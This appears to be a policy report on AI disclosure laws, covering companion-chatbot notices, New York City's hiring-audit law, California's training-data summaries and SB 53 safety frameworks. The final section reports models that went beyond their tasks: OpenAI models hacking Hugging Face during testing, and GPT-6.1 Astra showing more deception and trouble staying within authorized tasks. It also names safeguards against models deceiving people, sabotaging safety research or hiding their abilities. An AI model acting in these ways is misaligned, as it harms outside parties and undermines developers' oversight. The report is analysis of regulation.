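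They also argue that a reminder could strengthen the attachment. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip about them at school or work. Confiding in someone tends to make people feel closer to them. A reminder that the chatbot is not a person might therefore reassure a user that it is safe to reveal more.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's most serious concern is for isolated people. Users can find comfort in a chatbot and also be sad that it isn't real, and a reminder may deepen that sadness at a bad moment. They warn that in extreme cases a reminder could encourage suicidal thoughts, because a user told that their companion doesn't exist in this reality may want to leave this reality to join the companion. One young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message. In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo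 adds that two teenagers who regularly talked to chatbots had both repeatedly written "I will shift" in their notebooks, a phrase from an online community interested in moving to alternate realities. She says it is unclear whether that interest led to risky chatbot use or whether other problems caused both.

These claims are not equally well supported. The evidence that users know what they are talking to is fairly direct. The claim that reminders increase confiding is inferred from research on human relationships and on why people confide in chatbots. The claim about suicide risk rests on a few cases, and nobody knows whether a reminder played any part in them. The article is an opinion paper and did not test reminders on anyone. It calls for research on their wording and timing, and accepts that they may be useful in some contexts, such as less emotional conversations.

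Supporters of the laws reasonably reply that people can know something without keeping it in mind. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, told Gothamist in *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that people know a chatbot is AI but start treating it like a human, and that a reminder "interrupts that process" of becoming attached. Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement also presented the notices as a way to interrupt extended use, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. *Beyond humanism* supports the premise, noting that users can know they are talking to a computer and still feel they are talking to "someone."

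Even if the premise is true, a reminder may not be strong enough to break the feeling. New York's schedule also looks poorly designed if the benefit comes from interruption. The notice at the start of a conversation doesn't interrupt anything, and most people will have stopped chatting before the next one is due three hours later. People who see the notice every day will probably stop noticing it, as they do with security warnings.

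Researchers could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning adult users of a companion app to see no message, a suggestion to take a break, or a statement that the companion isn't human, and tracking their time on the app, loneliness and distress for several weeks. If the suggestion worked as well as the statement, lawmakers could drop the statement, which might hurt isolated users. New York's notice is already milder than some critics assume. Campos-Castillo describes it as having to say that the companion can't feel human emotion, but New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) requires only a statement that the user is not communicating with a human.

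### Character.AI

Character.AI let users talk to invented characters or design their own. In February 2024, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after months of intimate conversations with one of its characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. The New York Times reported that Character.AI told users, in a message above every chat, that "everything Characters say is made up!" and that Setzer knew he was not talking to a real person.

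The company responded partly by disclosing more. It rewrote the message to remind users that the AI was not a real person, and began notifying people who had been on the site for an hour. By late 2024 it was giving users roughly the information that New York made compulsory a year later, and its time notifications came three times as often as the state required.

Other families sued, including the parents of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado. In late October 2025 the company announced it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters by November 25 and limit them to two hours a day until then. It also introduced age checks. In January 2026 it agreed to settle the lawsuits by Garcia and several other families.

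One death can't show how often disclaimers fail, since a teenager who read one and logged off would never appear in a lawsuit. But it is a clear example of the problem Laestadius and Campos-Castillo describe, in which the user already has the information a disclaimer provides. The product can also contradict the disclaimer, a weakness they don't emphasize. Garcia's lawsuit accused the company of programming its chatbot to pass itself off as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover. A line of small text at the top of the screen has to counter thousands of messages from a character designed to seem real.

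The company's ban on open-ended chats for minors doesn't depend on anyone noticing or understanding a message, but it can still fail if teenagers get past the age checks or move to another app. The company adopted the ban under pressure from lawsuits and public criticism, so it can't be credited to a disclosure law.

### Disclosure and conduct in the same statutes

Much of what the companion laws require is a change in how the chatbot behaves, though they are often described as disclosure laws. Two laws passed in 2026 focus even more on behavior. California's SB 1119, Adam's Law, is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. New York's S. 9051-B bans certain chatbot features for minors.

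| Duty | Where it applies | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Say that the chatbot isn't human | New York and California | Disclosure to users |
| Refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service | New York and California | Conduct (detecting the risk) and disclosure (giving the referral) |
| Publish the crisis protocol and report the number of referrals | California | Disclosure to the public and a regulator |
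| Limit minors to one hour per session and two hours a day by default | California, from July 2027 | Conduct |
| Prevent the chatbot from telling minors that it is human or has emotions | New York, from January 2027; California, from July 2027 | Conduct |
| Have an outside auditor check child safety and publish a summary | California, by 2029 for large operators | Audit and disclosure |

The crisis referral is the most promising disclosure in these laws. Like the browser warnings that people heed, it appears rarely, at a moment of danger, and offers something specific to do. A user who is thinking about suicide almost certainly knows that the chatbot is a machine, but may not know which number to call. However, the referral appears only if the operator's software recognizes the danger, so this disclosure depends on a rule about the operator's conduct.

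*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on relationships with chatbots, describes an experiment in which researchers sent more than 1,000 crisis messages to five companion apps. More than half of the replies were unhelpful or risky. Those apps are older than the current laws, so the result supports having a crisis protocol but doesn't show how well one works.

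California's annual reports, which start in July 2027, won't measure this well either. Operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued, and the office will publish the data. Suppose one company reports 10,000 referrals and another reports 1,000. The first may have more users in distress, more users overall, or software that is better at spotting danger. SB 243 limits the reports to the items it lists, which don't include the number of users or the number of missed crises.

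California's politicians at first preferred the lighter approach. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a children's chatbot bill that, as first introduced, would have banned "emotionally manipulative" chatbots for children (Axios, *California's next AI chatbots fight*, 2025). In his veto message, he pointed to the disclosures and crisis protocols in SB 243, which he had just signed (California Legislature records). Eleven months later he signed Adam's Law, which even OpenAI supported (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026).

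The reversal isn't evidence that SB 243's reminders failed, because they had been in effect for only eight months and Raine died before they existed. But he would have learned nothing new from them, since ChatGPT doesn't normally pretend to be a person.

Adam's Law keeps a notice for children but adds other protections. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires operators to either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children, so companies that never ask users' ages are covered too. Unless a parent changes the settings, the chatbot can't send push notifications or use earlier conversations to shape later ones, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and over. It must not express romantic interest in a child, discourage breaks or encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support. The law also limits sessions to one hour, which interrupts a long conversation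 much more than a reminder after three hours does.

The law also has stronger requirements for comprehension than most AI labeling rules. Disclosures have to be "reasonably calculated to be noticed and understood by a child," and by 2028 operators must run tests with children and parents to see whether they can find and use the safety features. The law sets no minimum success rate for these tests.

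Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors, apparently from January 1, 2027, but its own notices and time limits don't start until July 1. For those six months, California would not require break reminders for children. An operator would have to tell a child that a chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was human.

New York's ban is stricter in some respects. Hochul signed it in October 2026, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve kinds of unsafe feature, including flattery, claims to have a personal relationship with the user, and suggestions that the chatbot is alive. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. The earlier notice duty stays in force, but complying with it is no defense, whereas under California's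 bot law an operator avoids liability by disclosing that its bot is a bot. From January 1, 2027, it will be illegal in New York for a chatbot to act as a devoted friend to a 13-year-old, even if it reminds the child every three hours that it isn't human.

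## Hiring-audit notices in New York and training-data summaries in California

Anyone can check whether a companion app displays the required notice, but job applicants can't see whether software ranked their applications, and chatbot users can't see what data the chatbot was trained on. New York City and California, respectively, require companies to disclose these facts. Companies can satisfy both laws with documents that reveal little, and in New York an employer can often avoid the duty by deciding that the law doesn't apply.

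### The impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. It covers tools that score or rank job candidates, or employees seeking promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers can't use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

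The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which auditors calculate by race, by gender and for combinations of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool screens 100 men and 80 women, and advances 40 of the men and 24 of the women. The selection rates are 40 and 30 percent, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination and warrants a closer look. Advancing two more women would have raised the ratio to 0.81, so at a small employer a couple of decisions can change whether the ratio falls below 0.8.

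Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The published ratio may also be a poor measure of the employer's own hiring, because employers that use the same software can pool their data. For example, if the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women at one employer, that employer's ratio is 0.5. If the pool also includes 1,000 men and 1,000 women from other employers, and the tool advanced half of each group, the pooled ratio is about 0.95.

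Auditors can leave out groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data, and they have considerable freedom in how they work. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify how an auditor gets access to the algorithm or what evidence to collect.

### Null compliance

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices as if they were applying for jobs. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each.

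| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| With no open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

These figures probably miss some disclosures. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send to applicants directly. The sample also came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

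The study can't show that about 95 percent of employers broke the law, because the law applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. Under DCWP's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge that decision. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

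Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance." When an employer has posted nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it has broken the law. It may not use such software, may have decided its software is exempt, may never have heard of the law, or may be hiding a bad audit. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the compliance rate. If 10 percent of the 267 employers with jobs in the city used a covered tool, the 14 audits would mean about half complied. If 60 percent did, the rate would be about 9 percent.

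Null compliance also prevents unraveling, because people treat silence as bad news only if they know a score exists. A job applicant has no reason to assume that a silent employer is hiding a bad score, because the employer may not use the software at all.

The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet in a companion study by Groves and colleagues, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also found that one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8. The most likely explanation is that employers are hiding bad results, though the researchers can't prove it.

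Employers have a good reason to stay silent, because a published ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected applicant sue. Suppose, using invented figures, that publishing it creates a 10 percent chance of a lawsuit that costs $2 million, for an expected cost of $200,000. The maximum fine for a year of silence is $547,500, if the city counts one violation a day. Silence would then be cheaper unless the chance of that fine exceeded about 37 percent. The actual chance appears to be far lower.

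Applicants gained little even when employers complied. The students often failed to find the documents after clicking through more than 15 pages. The reports they found contained tables of ratios with almost no explanation, too little in every case to help someone decide whether to apply. An applicant who understood the ratios still wouldn't know whether the employer's human recruiters were more biased than its software. The notice must explain how to request an alternative, but the employer usually doesn't have to provide one.

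The law may have more effect on employers themselves, just as water utilities improved when they had to prepare reports. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using these tools for New York jobs to comply, though dropping the software reduces discrimination only if the people who replace it are less biased. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to bring change by making employers measure and discuss their tools.

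### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law up to June 2025. It called the enforcement system "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but when auditors called the city's hotline with test complaints, 75 percent of the calls never reached DCWP. In one case, the caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

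The agency had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. All 32 had already published something, so the review could not identify employers that had wrongly published nothing.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to fix how it handles complaints and to draw on the city's technology experts. It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them, citing limited resources. It also said there was no evidence of widespread noncompliance. The lack of evidence is poor reassurance, because null compliance prevents such evidence from appearing unless somebody with legal powers looks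 for it.

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since ordered a study of how these tools affect employees. Illinois has gone further. Since January 2026, it has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and banned discriminatory uses, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

### California's training-data summaries

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data since January 1, 2026. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material. The law applies to systems released since 2022 and does not exempt small companies.

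Developers have a harder time claiming that California's law doesn't apply to them, since anyone can see that Google, for example, offers a chatbot. The law's weakness is the content of the summaries. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three gaps between such laws and their goals.

The specification gap is the difference between what a law requires companies to disclose and what people need to know. AB 2013's supporters hoped it would help with privacy, copyright and bias, but each needs different information.

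| What someone wants to know | What they would need | What AB 2013 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Does the training data include personal information? | A truthful statement from the developer | That statement |
| Did the developer train on my drawing? | A way to search the training data | Whether any of the data is copyrighted |
| Does the data represent people like me? | A large random sample, or all of the data | Sources and general types of data |
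| Did the people who labeled the data get fair pay? | Details of who they were and what they earned | Nothing |

Google wrote in its published summary that its datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright." An illustrator cannot tell from this whether they include a particular drawing. The bill originally required "a description" of the data, but legislators weakened this to "a high-level summary" after objections about feasibility and trade secrets.

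The enforcement gap concerns whether anyone can make companies publish a summary and check that it is true. OpenAI's summary groups its data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives 2018 as the approximate year collection began (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). An outsider can't verify any of this by questioning ChatGPT, because a model may be unable to repeat a passage it learned from and can sometimes produce, word for word, a passage that was never in its training data. The public therefore has to trust the company's account, much as it does with self-reported pollution data.

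AB 2013 names no enforcement agency and sets no penalty of its own. The state attorney general can probably sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows up to $2,500 per violation, and the state's Justice Department has requested money to enforce the disclosure requirement. Suing is harder for private plaintiffs because an artist, for example, would have to show a financial loss from the missing disclosure itself, rather than from the use of the artwork. As in New York, disclosing details can be riskier for a company than withholding them, because a detailed summary could help someone bring a much larger copyright or privacy case.

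Food labels, which inspired many proposals for AI transparency, can be inaccurate without regular checks. Shen and colleagues cite a 1994 sample in which the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48 percent of products were labeled with the wrong vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random sampling.

The impact gap arises when publishing information doesn't change what developers do. Anthropic's summary was the most detailed of the three that Shen and colleagues examined, and it tries to address every required topic. But a reader who objects to the company's data practices has few alternatives, because most leading developers train on as much of the internet as they can. Developers therefore have little reason to fear losing customers. A company can also protect itself by overreporting. After a US law made food companies declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient,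 because companies were less likely to be punished for overreporting it than for leaving it out. Similarly, Google's statement that its training data "may include" copyrighted material would remain true if the company used much less of it, so Google would get no credit for using less.

Shen and colleagues wrote their paper as the law was taking effect, so their account of the impact gap is a prediction. This prediction fits earlier evidence that companies respond most when a disclosure can show them failing a clear standard, and AB 2013 doesn't set one.

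### The constitutional limit on compelled speech

In the United States, making a company publish information regulates its speech, so disclosure laws must satisfy the First Amendment. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains the three tests courts apply to such laws.

| Test | When it applies | What the law must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | It is narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest; few laws pass |
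| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | It directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Some required commercial disclosures | The disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unduly burdensome; most laws pass |

Courts disagree about which disclosures qualify for the less strict tests. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a local rule requiring shops to warn customers about radiation from cell phones. But in 2024 it applied strict scrutiny and blocked a California law requiring social media companies to report how they moderate hate speech and misinformation.

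Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop California from enforcing AB 2013 against it. The company argues that the law compels speech, is too vague and destroys the value of its trade secrets. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare products, and chose the *Central Hudson* test. But he wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" later in the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

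The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28. xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny. California argues that the law requires factual information about a product. *xAI v. Bonta* (Knight Institute, 2026) describes the free-speech group's brief in favor of a relaxed test. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily. The disclosure duty remains in force, and the lower court has paused its proceedings.

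AB 2013 could be vulnerable under the *Central Hudson* test whether its summaries are vague or detailed. Bernal noted that further evidence might show that high-level summaries are of limited use to consumers, which would make it harder to argue that the law directly advances the state's interest. The vague summaries already published could support xAI on that point. If California demanded more detail, the summaries would be more useful, but xAI would have a stronger argument that the law forces companies to reveal trade secrets and goes further than necessary.

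A recent climate case suggests where the First Amendment may limit mandated disclosure. On November 9 the Ninth Circuit let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It held that requiring reports on climate-related financial risk and on emissions from sources such as suppliers and customers probably violates the First Amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). AB 2013 looks more like the requirement the court allowed, because it asks developers for facts about their own datasets. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts rather than judgments. That distinction could be a problem for laws that make developers assess risks, such as SB 53.

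### What a better mandate would need

New York most urgently needs a register. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that turns information about applicants into a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result, and publishing all audits in one place. The city could also require every sizable employer to state each year whether it uses such a system. Failing to answer would break the law, and an employer that used a system but denied it would be making a false statement. Researchers could finally calculate a compliance rate. California already has a register of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, and has taken action against brokers that failed to sign up. A similar register of AI developers, with a standard form, would make their training-data summaries easier to find and compare.

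A regulator also needs access to what the disclosure describes. Most employers rent hiring software from vendors, so they and their auditors usually can't inspect the underlying system or its training data. In California, a regulator could search training data confidentially on behalf of artists and writers, which would answer the illustrator's question without publishing the dataset. A federal court has already let copyright owners inspect OpenAI's training data in a lawsuit. Searching the data would still require scarce expertise, because a simple text search misses paraphrases and translations.

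Finally, a bad result needs a consequence. New York could set a minimum impact ratio, though Wright and colleagues acknowledge that any floor would be arbitrary and blunt. Auditors might also be tempted to raise results that fall just short of it, as Los Angeles inspectors apparently did at 90 points. Since two decisions can shift a small employer's ratio from 0.75 to 0.81, a low ratio should probably trigger an investigation rather than an automatic ban. Employers would also have to lose more by hiding a bad audit than by publishing it. The city could raise fines, or lawmakers could give some legal protection to employers that publish a poor result and promptly fix the problem.

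Attaching a consequence to training-data summaries is harder because there is no agreement on what counts as a bad one. If courts decide that training on copyrighted work is fair use, an illustrator could prove that a company used their drawings and still have no claim against it.

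## Published safety frameworks of frontier AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework for managing severe risks from their models, and to follow it. The duty to follow the framework goes beyond pure disclosure, such as a training-data summary, which describes what a company has already done and doesn't commit it to anything. But each company still decides what to commit to in its framework.

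### What SB 53 requires

The law covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. If such a company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it counts as a large frontier developer and needs a framework. Other covered companies don't need one, but they must still publish a transparency report whenever they release a new frontier model.

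Frameworks have to address only "catastrophic risk," which California, New York and Illinois define in the same way, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model would also have to give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. This definition excludes a hack that costs hospitals $400 million and a chatbot that harms its users in separate incidents, however many users it harms.

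A framework must explain how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and who inside the company is responsible. The developer can change the framework at any time, but must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

The transparency report gives basic facts about a model, such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. A separate duty covers critical safety incidents.

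SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a company follows its framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the state attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

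The law also protects whistleblowers who report a violation, or a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. Large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. But legislators amended the bill to replace "an employee" with "a covered employee" (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025), which in practice means staff whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who discovered that a published safety claim was false would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025) criticizes these late amendments in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

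Two other states have copied most of SB 53. The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
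| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Same | Same | All general-purpose models, with stricter duties usually above 10^25 operations |
| Safety framework | Published | Published | Published | Goes to the EU's AI Office under a voluntary code |
| Duty to reduce severe risks | Only as the framework promises | Same | Same | Yes, for the most capable models |
| Yearly outside audit of compliance | No | No | Yes | No, but the code calls for outside testing in many cases |
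| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European law is stricter about conduct but gives the public less information, since regulators rather than journalists receive the full documents. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three US state laws together have become a de facto national standard because developers offer the same models nationwide.

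### Trust but verify

The idea behind SB 53 comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing an earlier bill that would have required safety testing of some models before release. The report based its principles on "trust but verify."

*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI changes so fast that rules written now may entrench the wrong policy, but waiting could leave the public exposed to serious harm. Companies have most of the expertise, so SB 53 lets them design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose the evidence. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims and use what they learn to write better rules.

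Publication is also supposed to make developers' promises enforceable. Several leading developers had voluntary frameworks before SB 53, but a company that ignored its framework risked little more than bad publicity. Now California's attorney general can sue a developer that doesn't follow its framework, much as the Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that breaks its privacy policy. SB 53 goes further by requiring developers to have a framework and specifying the topics it must cover.

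The theory is reasonable, though some of its defenders have ties to the policy. One of the Carnegie writers co-led the California report and now works at Anthropic. Another now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' confidential summaries.

The law also relies much more on trust than on verification. The California report warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and called for independent verification, in a passage quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. They also replaced a protocol describing a company's testing procedures "in specific detail" with a framework describing its general approach. Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to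 Finish Line* (2025) reports that the bill was weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

### Did OpenAI follow its framework?

California's AI safety law faced its first public test in early February 2026, five weeks after it took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. This programming model was the company's first to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken this framework and therefore the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

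OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards when a model posed a high cybersecurity risk, to stop the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex did not have.

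One dispute is about the framework's wording. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode disagreed that the text was ambiguous. The clarification is poor evidence that OpenAI's staff always intended this reading, though they may have, because the company published it with the release it excused. OpenAI could have amended the framework before releasing the model.

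The other dispute is over whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, and admitted it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Outsiders could not settle the question because they had seen neither the experts' reasoning nor the full results.

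The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and no public ruling or fine appears to have followed. Publication did let an intermediary spot a possible breach within days and made OpenAI explain itself. But the model stayed on the market, and other developers still don't know whether California accepts OpenAI's interpretation.

A later complaint about OpenAI is easier to check. In May 2026 the company published a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to meet legal requirements. The framework commits OpenAI to assessing each new model for cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and assigning it a risk tier from one to three in each category. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the safety reports for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra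 contained no tiers.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations. It had assessed both models under the Preparedness Framework and placed Astra in the highest category for cybersecurity, "critical." But according to the Midas Project, that framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, so it would still be hard to justify leaving out a whole category.

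California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, after the company's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing. The suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies, which closely resembles the theory behind SB 53. If the court agrees, the ruling will show that a company's public safety claims can be enforced, but under a consumer protection law much older than SB 53.

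### Have companies become more open?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by Stanford researchers, scores AI developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports an average score of just over 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 each.

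The indicators changed and new companies were added between the two editions, so part of the fall comes from a harder test and a different group. The scores came out shortly before SB 53 took effect, so they are a baseline for judging the law rather than evidence that it failed. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose far more than the leading developers do, though IBM has less to lose by revealing how it builds its models.

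Companies have also weakened the frameworks themselves. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it stopped treating persuasion as one of the severe risks it tracked. It also said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, with SB 53 already in force, Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train a more capable model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance, according to TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). Anthropic instead promised to publish more information about risks.

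SB 53 does not prevent a company from changing a pledge in its safety framework. Anthropic had to publish the new version of its framework and explain the change, and then had to follow the new version instead. If a framework is supposed to restrain a company when safety becomes expensive, letting the company rewrite it at that point removes much of the restraint. Someone who thinks the original pledge was unrealistic may still see the revision as honest.

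Regulation does seem to have widened OpenAI's promises on paper. The four risks in its newer framework match the four that companies are asked to assess under the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, including manipulation, which OpenAI had stopped tracking a year earlier. In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI did not carry out these wider promises in its next releases.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

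Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the tests had found more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

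Safety frameworks are supposed to produce decisions like this, and SB 53 may have contributed to this one. If OpenAI had released the model, it would have had to publish a summary of its risk assessment while a watchdog was comparing its reports with its promises. Fear of that attention could have influenced the decision, as in the telltale heart effect.

But OpenAI had other strong reasons to hold the model back. It was already under formal investigation over the Hugging Face intrusion, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In August it had slowed the release of Astra over cybersecurity risks and paused part of its training for two weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). A model that goes beyond its instructions is also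 a worse product. OpenAI had published safety reports with its major models for years before any state required them, so it probably would have expected to publish something about this one even without a legal requirement.

No public evidence seems to link the decision to a disclosure duty. Jain attributed the decision to the company's own standards. Internal documents, which the attorney general could request, might show whether anyone raised SB 53 when deciding. Until such evidence emerges, it would be a mistake to count the shelving as a success for the law.

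The episode also shows a gap in SB 53, which requires a transparency report only when a company releases a model. Because OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it owed the public no report on it. The state should receive a summary of any assessment of the risks from the model's internal use, but that summary is confidential. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and to require companies to monitor them for serious incidents. It had opposed the bill that Newsom vetoed and did not support SB 53 until after he signed it.

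### Weak promises and claims nobody can check

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that under SB 53 "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." A company can publish a weak framework and comply with it fully. The law may even encourage weak frameworks, because companies can break a precise promise more easily than a vague one.

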